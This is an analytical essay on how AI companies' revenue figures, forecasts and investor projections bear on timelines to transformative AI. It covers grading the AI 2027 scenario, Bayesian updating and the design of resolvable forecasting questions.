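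The accurate predictions for 2025 and 2026 also lend little support to the scenario's predictions for 2027. The AI Futures Project based the first two years largely on extrapolating existing trends, and someone who expected AI to stall in 2027 could have done the same. One reader of the newsletter Second Thoughts complained that *AI 2027* tells two stories, one in which ordinary progress continues until early 2027 and another in which AI suddenly takes over most white-collar work, and that the first doesn't imply the second. The scenario's revenue growth accelerates only in the second story, where OpenBrain is earning $191 billion a year by October 2027, nearly twice the mid-2027 figure.

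### How the scenario's authors graded it

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the scenario's final phase, from automated coding to superintelligence, would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in chips and staff moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

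Second Thoughts reported that revenue was at 80% of the prediction, but Lifland replied that the 80% was an average of the grades for revenue and company valuation. Valuation was at 44% of the predicted pace, so revenue must have been at about 116% if the two had equal weight. By spring 2026, revenue was further ahead and valuation was roughly on schedule, with the leading companies worth close to the scenario's April figure of $1 trillion. The recovery in valuations adds little new evidence, since investors were largely responding to the same sales.

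The grade for uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up a developer's software research as a whole, was far worse, at 17%. This uplift is usually smaller than coding uplift. Most of the shortfall came from a mistake about the starting point, so the 17% doesn't mean that uplift grew at a sixth of the predicted rate. When Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario, METR hadn't yet published its trial in which programmers took longer with early-2025 AI tools than without them. The AI Futures Project later decided that uplift in late 2025 was about the same as it had originally thought uplift was in early 2025.

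An invented example shows how this lowers the grade. Suppose the scenario predicts that uplift will rise from 1.3x to 1.6x, while real uplift rises from 1.05x to 1.35x. Both rise by 0.3, but measured from the scenario's starting point of 1.3x, real uplift has gained only 0.05 of the expected 0.3, or 17%.

In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives because AI speeds up AI research, while revenue mainly pays for the chips. If revenue is ahead of the scenario but the research speedup is behind, the developer can afford its research programme, but a forecaster should put the milestones later than revenue alone would suggest. The *AI 2027* team did something similar, lengthening its timelines during 2025 even though revenue slightly beat its prediction.

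Uplift is also much harder to observe than revenue, so the grade could be wrong. The AI Futures Project calls its estimates highly uncertain. Kokotajlo argued in reply to Second Thoughts that revenue is "pretty directly related to real-world AI capabilities". He is right that sales show AI doing useful work for customers, but an AI customer-service agent can earn a lot of money without speeding up AI research.

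The gap may have closed since then. *AI 2027* predicted a 1.9x uplift in software research by the end of 2026. It assumed that this research supplies about half of AI progress and that more computing power supplies the rest, so overall progress would be 0.5 × 1.9 + 0.5 = 1.45 times as fast as without AI's help. In November, Lifland and colleagues used METR's report on Anthropic to estimate a speed-up of 1.7 times. If the 1.45 and 1.7 figures both describe overall progress, uplift was ahead of schedule too. But METR's range was wide, and Anthropic is only one company.

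### What long timelines predict

Long timelines are harder to check because many of the arguments for them don't include revenue figures. For example, Second Thoughts, as quoted by a reader, summarises the view that AI is a "normal technology" in three claims: success on benchmarks and in coding won't carry over easily to other work, companies will adopt AI slowly, and AI won't become radically superhuman. None of these claims implies a particular amount of revenue in 2028, so a forecaster has to infer how revenue would grow.

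You and Bye describe a plausible slowdown. As AI companies approach the size of today's largest firms, they exhaust the easy improvements and run out of new customers, and their growth falls from 3x a year to 2x, then to 50%, then to the 20% to 30% typical of mature technology giants. You and Bye present this as a natural expectation that events in 2026 have called into question, not as their own forecast.

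Starting from OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run-rate of $131 billion in October 2026, and taking 25% for the last year, this path gives:

$$131 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1.5 \times 1.25 \approx \$1{,}470 \text{ billion in October 2030}$$

Erdil's rule, in which the growth rate falls by 30% with each doubling, gives a similar combined run-rate of about $1.3 trillion by October 2030, starting from growth of 3x a year. Both paths end above 1% of world output. A trillion-dollar AI industry in 2030 therefore shouldn't surprise forecasters with long timelines, so it wouldn't show that forecasters with short timelines were right.

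If growth had slowed to 3x in 2026, the combined run-rate would have been about $72 billion by the end of October. The actual figure was 80% higher. But *AI 2027* also projected about 3x growth for its leading company in 2026, so the short-timeline and long-timeline predictions were nearly the same, and both were too low.

The surprising sixfold growth is stronger evidence against long timelines that assume companies will take many years to adopt AI than against those that assume language models will hit a limit. Customers could adopt coding agents very quickly even if the models never learn to run a research programme. Such a limit might not show up in sales for a year or more, because new users would keep adopting existing models.

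The level of revenue can also support longer timelines. When combined revenue was about $60 billion a year in spring 2026, Second Thoughts argued that this was extremely high for such a young technology but extremely low for models with such good benchmark scores. If a model could do hours of expert work as reliably as its scores suggest, customers should be paying far more for it. The shortfall is evidence that the scores leave out something that matters at work, or that companies are slow to change. It should make forecasters trust benchmark-based timelines a little less, though revenue has more than doubled since spring 2026.

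### What developers tell investors

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish or leak revenue projections, which look modest for companies whose leaders talk about AGI arriving soon. In 2025, OpenAI projected about $100 billion for 2028. By February 2026, it was projecting more than $280 billion for 2030, according to Fortune (2026). The website Live in the Future lists a projection of $190 billion to $200 billion for Anthropic in 2028, though this is much weaker evidence than a filing. Anthropic could reach that range by growing about 1.7x a year from its October run-rate.

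People sceptical of short timelines can argue that these amounts are too low for a company that expects AGI. OpenAI's $280 billion would be about 0.24% of today's world output, while Erdil estimated that AI able to do all remote work could earn $20 trillion a year. The mismatch is especially clear at Anthropic, which predicted powerful AI by early 2027 but, according to Muppidi, projected in early 2026 that its 2027 revenue would be $55 billion. If its executives believed both forecasts, they expected Anthropic's revenue in the first year of powerful AI to be less than a tenth of Walmart's. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the prediction of powerful AI only about a 6% chance of coming true.

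One reply is that investor projections are cautious. Investors lose trust in a company that misses its forecast, and they may not believe one that promises trillions. Anthropic's record fits this explanation well. It projected at most $18 billion for 2026 and earned $33 billion in the first nine months.

OpenAI's record doesn't fit as well. Early in 2025, a forecaster at Epoch AI put OpenAI's revenue for that year at a median of about $12 billion, in line with the company's own forecasts, and OpenAI earned $13.1 billion. FutureSearch reports that OpenAI's management suggested annualised revenue of "$70 billion or more" by the end of 2026, but one month before then, annualised revenue was $50 billion. Developers' projections can therefore be too high as well as too low.

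The other reply is that developers can't sell more than their chips can serve. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world's AI computing power at about 20 million H100 equivalents. If each earned $10,000 a year, which is Erdil's figure, they would earn $200 billion a year in total. OpenAI and Anthropic can take a larger share of the world's chips for a few years, but Epoch AI thinks that continuing to scale after that would require an economic transformation. A developer with AGI might also keep most of its chips for research and training, as the fictional company OpenBrain does in 2027.

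Limited chip capacity plausibly explains low revenue projections for the next year or two, since developers order chips well in advance. It doesn't explain low projections for 2030 well, because developers have time to order more chips by then and a chip running AGI should earn far more than $10,000 a year. OpenAI's latest plan also suggests that the company isn't counting on a transformation. It projects $840 billion of revenue from 2026 to 2030, including about $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027. If growth is steady after 2027, that total implies revenue rising about 46% a year to roughly $325 billion in 2030.

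These projections are therefore some evidence about what developers are willing to tell investors, and only weak evidence about AGI. One criticism of *AI 2027* shows the danger of relying on them. *Comments on “AI 2027”* called Dean's forecast of $140 billion for 2027 implausible because OpenAI expected only about $125 billion in 2029. But Dean's forecast assumed the scenario's rapid progress and applied to whichever company was leading, and OpenAI has since raised its projection for 2027 to $105 billion.

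### How far a forecaster should update

A likelihood ratio turns the comparison into a change of belief. Take a forecaster who gave short timelines a 30% chance at the start of 2026, and who thought that combined revenue growth above 5x a year was twice as likely under short timelines. Growth was then 6x. The forecaster multiplies the prior odds by the ratio:

$$\frac{0.30}{0.70} \times 2 \approx 0.857, \qquad \frac{0.857}{1 + 0.857} \approx 46\%$$

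The size of the update depends on a ratio that nobody can look up:

| Likelihood ratio for growth above 5x | Chance of short timelines after the update |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 18% |
| 1 | 30% |
| 1.5 | 39% |
| 2 | 46% |
| 3 | 56% |
| 5 | 68% |

A ratio between 1 and 2 seems most defensible for 2026. *AI 2027* and the slowing path both had around 3x growth, which suggests a ratio close to 1. But some people with short timelines, such as Larsen, expected 10x growth to continue, and few people with long timelines did, which raises the ratio above 1. A ratio of 5 would require the actual growth to have been very unlikely under long timelines, and it wasn't, since a temporary surge from coding agents would produce the same growth.

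Second Thoughts gives a more general reason for small updates: fast and slow views make similar predictions until AI is close to AGI. Lifland thought this was overstated. He expects plenty of evidence before then, though he warns that it must be interpreted carefully. In February, he and Kokotajlo guessed that even by the end of 2026 it would be hard to be very confident whether the final phase would begin in 2027.

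#### Counting the same evidence twice

Many forecasters updated on better coding agents before they saw the revenue those agents brought in. If they then apply the full ratio for revenue, they count some of the evidence twice. The correct calculation multiplies the ratio for capability by the ratio for revenue *among cases where that capability has already appeared*:

$$\frac{P(C \mid S)}{P(C \mid L)} \times \frac{P(R \mid C, S)}{P(R \mid C, L)}$$

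Here *S* and *L* are short and long timelines, *C* is the arrival of reliable coding agents and *R* is revenue growth above 5x.

The difference can be large. Let reliable agents have a 60% chance of arriving in a given year under short timelines and a 20% chance under long ones. If they arrive, growth exceeds 5x with a probability of 60%, and if they don't, with a probability of 10%, whichever timeline is true. Then

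$$P(R \mid S) = 0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 40\%$$

$$P(R \mid L) = 0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 20\%$$

As in the earlier example, fast revenue growth on its own is twice as likely under short timelines as under long ones. But a forecaster who has already seen the agents has raised the probability of short timelines from 30% to 56%. Given the agents, fast revenue growth has a 60% chance under both short and long timelines, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the forecaster should stay at 56%. Multiplying the odds by 2 would wrongly raise the probability to 72%.

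In practice, revenue probably adds some evidence beyond benchmarks, because customers notice failures that benchmarks miss. If its likelihood ratio after accounting for capability were 1.2, the forecaster would move from 56% to 61%. Anthropic's run-rate, retention rate and valuation all rose partly because the same customers bought more Claude, so a forecaster also shouldn't treat them as three separate reasons to update.

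### Paths to 2030

The table shows how OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue run-rate would change in several possible futures, starting from $131 billion in October 2026. The interpretations assume that accounting methods stay the same and that there is no large shift of business to other developers.

| Growth in each year to October | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 | Which timelines it favours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
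| 5x every year | $655 billion | $3.3 trillion | $82 trillion | Short, strongly by 2028 |
| 3x every year | $393 billion | $1.2 trillion | $10.6 trillion | Fits both until 2028, then short |
| 3x, 2x, 1.5x, 1.25x | $393 billion | $786 billion | $1.5 trillion | Fits both until 2028, then long |
| 2x, 1.5x, 1.25x, 1.25x | $262 billion | $393 billion | $614 billion | Long |
| 1.5x, 1.5x, 8x, 8x | $197 billion | $295 billion | $19 trillion | Looks long until 2028, then short |

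The second and third paths are identical for a year, so if revenue triples by October 2027, forecasters will still not know which one revenue is following. They will learn much more from the growth rate in 2028. You and Bye calculate that about six years of tripling would make AI revenue as large as today's world economy, so each further year of tripling makes an ordinary slowdown less plausible.

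The developers' own projections are closest to the fourth path. Assuming steady growth, OpenAI's plan implies about $150 billion in revenue in 2028, and adding the projection for Anthropic brings the total to roughly $350 billion. If the companies meet these targets but don't exceed them, their revenue will be evidence for long timelines.

That reading could be wrong if developers follow the last path. They might spend two years using their best models and most of their chips for research, then release something that can do most office jobs. Until the release, their sales would look like those of a maturing software industry. Forecasters would need evidence from inside the companies to tell the two apart.

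## Write a revenue signpost that can be checked

To tell the paths to 2030 apart, a forecaster has to decide in advance which figure to look up and what each possible value would mean. Otherwise, almost any revenue figure can seem to support what they already believed. Forecasters have written questions of this kind since 2024, and many had avoidable faults.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

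The website AI Digest ran the largest test, surveying 421 people between November 2024 and January 2025. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025), one question was about the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI's publicly reported annualised revenues (monthly revenue times 12) by the end of 2025. The median answer was $16 billion. The outcome was $30.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

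Some respondents may have forecast total revenue for the year, which would be lower. Epoch AI doubts that this explains much, because nine of the 33 people who gave reasons referred to annualised revenue and only two clearly meant the full year. A more serious problem was the starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on an August 2024 number for OpenAI. By the end of 2024 the true figure was about $6.4 billion. The size of the miss splits into an error in the starting figure and an error in growth:

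$$\frac{30.4}{16} = \frac{6.4}{4.7} \times \frac{30.4/6.4}{16/4.7} \approx 1.36 \times 1.40$$

If respondents made their forecasts by multiplying the figure they were given, nearly half of the miss came from that figure being out of date. The rest came from expecting growth of about 3.4x when actual growth was about 4.8x.

These respondents were unusually bullish about AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that respondents who gave dates up to 2030 did about as well across the whole survey as those who gave later dates. High revenue in 2025 therefore probably surprised both groups, so it is weak evidence for either group's timelines.

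Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported annualized revenues* (2024) put the same question to volunteers. In February 2025, the median of seven forecasts was $15.7 billion. Metaculus (2025) ran a separate copy for a Harvard student group, and the median forecast of nine members was $18.2 billion. In November, the estimate on Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* was only $20.6 billion, although the latest reported run-rates for OpenAI and Anthropic already added up to about $20 billion. Few people were forecasting, and some had probably not updated their answers.

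Forecasters have also been too optimistic. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, noted that OpenAI's revenue run-rate had doubled in six months to $2 billion that February. He wrote, in a passage quoted in Manifold's *When will OpenAI’s revenue run rate exceed $10B*, that the trend would take it to about $10 billion by late 2024 or early 2025. Doubling every six months gives April 2025. OpenAI probably passed $10 billion around June 2025, judging by its run-rates at the end of 2024 and in August 2025, so April was closer than his estimate.

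The table compares forecasts for 2026 with the latest figures. SiliconANGLE (2026) published its analysts' revenue projections in February. Epoch AI extrapolated Anthropic's and OpenAI's growth rates to estimate when Anthropic would overtake OpenAI, and Manifold's *Will Anthropic’s revenue run rate overtake OpenAI’s in 2026* let people bet play money on whether it would. Ajeya Cotra gave her forecast in the post where she scored her 2025 predictions.

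| Question | Forecast | Latest figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's revenue in 2026 (SiliconANGLE) | about $40 billion | on course for about $35 billion |
| Anthropic's revenue in 2026 (SiliconANGLE) | $15 billion to $20 billion | on course for about $54 billion |
| When Anthropic's run-rate passes OpenAI's (Epoch AI) | mid-2026 | April or May 2026 |
| Whether that happens in 2026 (Manifold) | 45% in March | yes |
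| Run-rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2026 (Cotra) | $110 billion, with a 20% chance of more than $300 billion | $131 billion in October, without xAI |

The forecasts that were too low mostly missed the surge from coding agents. Epoch AI's extrapolation came closest because it assumed that Anthropic would keep growing about 10x a year. This suggests that a forecaster who expects growth to slow should say when and why, though it doesn't make extrapolation reliable.

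AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated their survey in January 2026 and again asked about revenue. Those questions can resolve once December's figures are known.

### Signposts that are still open

Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic have revenue of at least $100B* (2025) covers revenue in 2027. The forecast was 82.5% when only two people had answered, but by October 2025, 141 forecasters put it at 54%. Anthropic could now reach $100 billion in 2027 with sales only 23% above their October 2026 level. A "yes" has become likely whether timelines are short or long, so the question is no longer much use as a signpost.

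You and Bye suggest watching whether OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue triples again in the year to August 2027, which would take it from $105 billion to $315 billion. By the end of October it was $131 billion, slightly ahead of that pace. To reach $315 billion, it would have to grow 2.4x in the remaining ten months.

In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey of experts and skilled amateur forecasters, the median expert expected leading AI companies to be worth $20 million per employee by the end of 2030, up from $14.2 million in late 2025. At its offering price, Anthropic was worth about $1.09 trillion, based on the share count implied by Ehsan's figures. It very likely has far fewer than the 54,000 or so employees that would bring its value per employee down to $20 million. But its valuation mostly shows that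 investors expect high profits, and they may be wrong.

The institute also asked when there would be three companies worth $10 billion each with at most five full-time employees each. The median expert gave a 50% chance by the end of 2032 and 5% by the end of 2027. This question bears more directly on AI timelines, because a company that small would normally need AI to do most of its work, though it could also reach that valuation by owning a popular cryptocurrency.

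Some financial signposts describe a downturn instead. Transformer's *Nine AI predictions for 2026* (2026) predicted that the AI bubble would deflate or pop, noting that OpenAI was seeking a valuation about 40 times its annualised revenue. The prediction would be easier to check if it named a company, an amount and a date. Even if share prices halved, customers could still be buying more AI.

The AI Futures Project's suggestion that revenue from coding AI might soon exceed the combined income of all software engineers also needs more detail. The United States has roughly 1.7 million software developers. At an average of $140,000 a year, they earn about $240 billion. If the world has 30 million who earn $40,000 on average, the total is $1.2 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run-rate from all products is about 55% of the US figure and 11% of the world figure, and neither company publishes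 how much of that comes from coding.

Even with a fixed total, this signpost could mislead in both directions. Cheap AI might lead companies to order ten times as much software, so that their AI bills exceeded engineers' pay while they still needed the engineers. Or AI might do all of the engineers' present work at a tenth of the cost, and US sales would then reach only $24 billion. The threshold should also use engineers' income in a fixed year, such as 2025, because AI could push their pay down.

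### Choices that change the answer

A question about "the AI industry" could have answers that differ by a factor of nearly three. Gartner (2026) forecasts worldwide spending of $64 billion on AI models and platforms in 2026, but probably leaves out many consumer and office products. OpenAI and Anthropic alone are on course to earn $89 billion, and You and Bye cite an estimate of about $175 billion a year for the generative AI industry in June. Naming the companies in the question avoids this problem, though the answer can then change when customers switch between them.

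The choice between a run-rate and recognised revenue can reverse a result. One Manifold market is about whether *AI 2027*'s prediction of $45 billion in revenue for 2026 will come true, and a later clarification specified calendar-year revenue. For OpenAI, the market would resolve no on calendar-year revenue of about $35 billion, but yes on a run-rate of $50 billion. Recognised revenue is better for settling a question because companies must report it under common rules. Ehsan notes that Anthropic's run-rate can include money from customers it later finds breaking its usage policies.

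The choice between gross and net booking matters most when two companies' revenues are close. In April 2026 Anthropic's run-rate was $30 billion before the cloud companies' cut and roughly $25 billion to $28 billion after it. OpenAI's was somewhere between $25 billion and $27 billion. Whether Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI therefore depended on the accounting method, and the rules of Manifold's market on that question don't specify one. Anthropic's run-rate rose to $47 billion in May, after which the choice of method no longer affected the answer.

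A signpost's resolution date has to come after its source publishes the figures. Metaculus plans to resolve its $100 billion question on 3 January 2028, but companies usually publish their annual accounts in February or March. Manifold's overtaking market is ambiguous because it counts a lead "at any point during 2026" but relies on the most recent figures at the end of December. If Anthropic had taken the lead in May and lost it in November, traders could have argued for either answer.

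Questions that accept press reports are vulnerable to bad leaks, such as the $70 billion figure for OpenAI. A lower figure didn't appear until nine days later. Manifold's *OpenAI 2027 Revenue* resolves to "a consensus of reliable sources", which wouldn't have settled which figure was right during those nine days.

Mergers can add revenue that has nothing to do with AI. After AI Digest wrote its 2025 question, xAI bought the social network X, and the organisers had to promise to estimate xAI's AI revenue separately. The Metaculus question includes Google DeepMind, whose sales to outside customers Google doesn't report. Question writers should exclude companies whose AI revenue nobody can look up, and explain in advance how they will treat acquisitions.

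A useful question also needs a range of thresholds wide enough to be informative when it resolves. Manifold's named ranges for OpenAI's 2027 revenue stop at $100 billion, but OpenAI now projects $105 billion, which would fall under "Other". The Information reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had once projected a combined $85 billion for 2027, which they will probably exceed in 2026. Stating thresholds as growth factors helps because they go out of date more slowly than dollar amounts.

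### A question for November 2027

OpenAI has yet to publish a prospectus, so a question that resolves only from securities filings has to be about Anthropic:

> What will Anthropic's revenue for July to September 2027 be, divided by its revenue for the same months of 2026?

The rules are:

- Both figures come from the income statement in Anthropic's first Form 10-Q for the quarter, the report that listed US companies file after each of their first three quarters. It should appear by mid-November 2027. If there is no such filing by the end of 2027, the question is void.
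- Revenue means total revenue under US accounting rules, with cloud sales booked as they are in that filing.
- If Anthropic buys another company after September 2026, subtract any revenue that the filing attributes to it. If another company buys Anthropic and it stops filing its own accounts, the question is void.
- Later corrections don't change the answer.
- The possible answers are below 2, from 2 to 4, and above 4.

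Taking both figures from one filing avoids most problems caused by accounting changes. For example, if Anthropic switched to net booking, it would normally restate the 2026 figure on the same basis. Comparing the same quarter in two years also keeps any summer lull from distorting the growth rate.

Based on the revenue Anthropic has reported for 2026, the thresholds are $33.9 billion and $67.8 billion. If sales stayed at October's run-rate, the answer would be 1.2. Tripling, which fits both short and long timelines until 2028, falls in the middle range. An answer above 4 would require sales of more than $271 billion a year, well above the reported projection for all of 2028.

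A low answer could mean that customers had moved to OpenAI. If Anthropic's revenue grew 1.8x while OpenAI's grew 4x from its third-quarter figure of $10 billion, the two together would have grown 2.6x, which is in the middle range. If OpenAI has published accounts by then, the forecaster should use the combined growth factor with the same thresholds. If it hasn't, press reports can't change the official answer but can be a reason to update less.

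### Deciding in advance what to conclude

Before the result is known, the forecaster should write down how likely each answer is under short and long timelines. The table gives an example, with invented numbers, for a forecaster who gives short timelines a 30% chance.

| Answer | Chance if timelines are short | Chance if timelines are long | Belief in short timelines afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
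| Above 4 | 25% | 10% | 52% |
| 2 to 4 | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Below 2 | 25% | 40% | 21% |

With these numbers, a high answer would change the forecast a lot, but the forecaster gives it only about a 15% chance. A middle answer would leave the forecast unchanged, and the forecaster should then ask the same question for 2028, when the paths separate. A low answer would change the forecast less than a high one because it is more likely.

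The three possible beliefs, weighted by how likely each answer is, average to the starting belief of 30%. Any forecaster can check their plan this way. If they would shorten their timeline after a high answer but explain away a low one, they expect, on average, to end up with a shorter timeline. They should either shorten it now or take the low answer more seriously.

#### If Anthropic pauses training or withholds a model

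Anthropic has already postponed training one powerful model because of security concerns, so the plan should cover postponements too. The question should still resolve on reported revenue, but a postponement changes how the forecaster interprets the answer.

If the company had withheld a much better model for the whole quarter, the forecaster could treat an answer below 2 as a middle answer, then check again after the model's first full quarter on sale. An answer above 4 would still count in full, because customers would have spent that much on older models.

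A pause in training delays the technology, so a forecast of the actual date of transformative AI should move later by about the length of the pause, even if revenue is high. But the forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a voluntary pause is no reason to change them. Low revenue after a long pause is only weak evidence that the models had stopped improving.

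These exceptions should apply only to pauses and withheld models that Anthropic has announced or disclosed in a filing, and only if they last at least a month. Otherwise a forecaster could use a rumour to excuse any disappointing figure.

### Would another measure work better?

A signpost gives a false alarm if it appears when transformative AI is still far off, and it misses if it doesn't appear when transformative AI is close. Each alternative to total revenue reduces one kind of error but has its own problems.

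| Measure | Possible false alarm | Possible miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total revenue | Many new customers adopt today's models | A developer keeps its best model for research |
| Revenue per dollar of computing | A chip shortage raises prices | A developer buys many more chips for training |
| Revenue from unsupervised agents | Agents handle routine emails but little else | Agents automate research inside the developer |
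| AI spending per employee at customers | Staff waste tokens, or a start-up resells Claude in its own product | Prices fall as fast as AI takes over work |
| Profit after computing costs | A developer stops training new models | A developer spends everything it earns on the next model |

Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing rose about fivefold between early 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, then dropped by 17% in the third quarter. METR's evidence suggests that the company's models were improving unusually fast during the year that included the drop. A forecaster who relied on this ratio would have revised their forecast in the wrong direction. The ratio is still useful for judging whether very fast revenue growth can last, because computing power can't grow tenfold every year.

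Profit did even worse, since Anthropic went from a profit to an operating loss that quarter. The result also depends on how profit is defined, because Ehsan reports that Anthropic's own adjusted measure still showed a profit of $2.46 billion. Stopping all research computing in the first half of 2026 would have raised Anthropic's profit by about $6.5 billion without improving its models.

Spending per employee is more promising because it can be compared with wages. The median firm buying AI in Ramp's data spent about $11 per employee in June 2026. If a firm pays its staff an average of $5,000 a month, spending 10% of its wage bill on AI would mean $500 per employee, about 46 times as much. Spending at that level by the median firm would be hard to explain by light use of chatbots, but total revenue can become very large if a billion people each spend a little. The two measures are therefore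 useful together. However, Ramp's customers aren't typical of all employers, and the median would miss a few firms that had replaced most of their staff.

Revenue from unsupervised agents would be closest to what we'd expect to see if timelines are short, but developers don't report it, and "unsupervised" is easy to define too loosely. Claude Code can work for hours without help, yet a programmer usually chooses the task and checks the result. A developer could instead publish how much of its revenue came from tasks that would take a skilled person at least a week and that the customer accepted without changes. An outside auditor could check a sample of those tasks, much as auditors already check a sample of sales.
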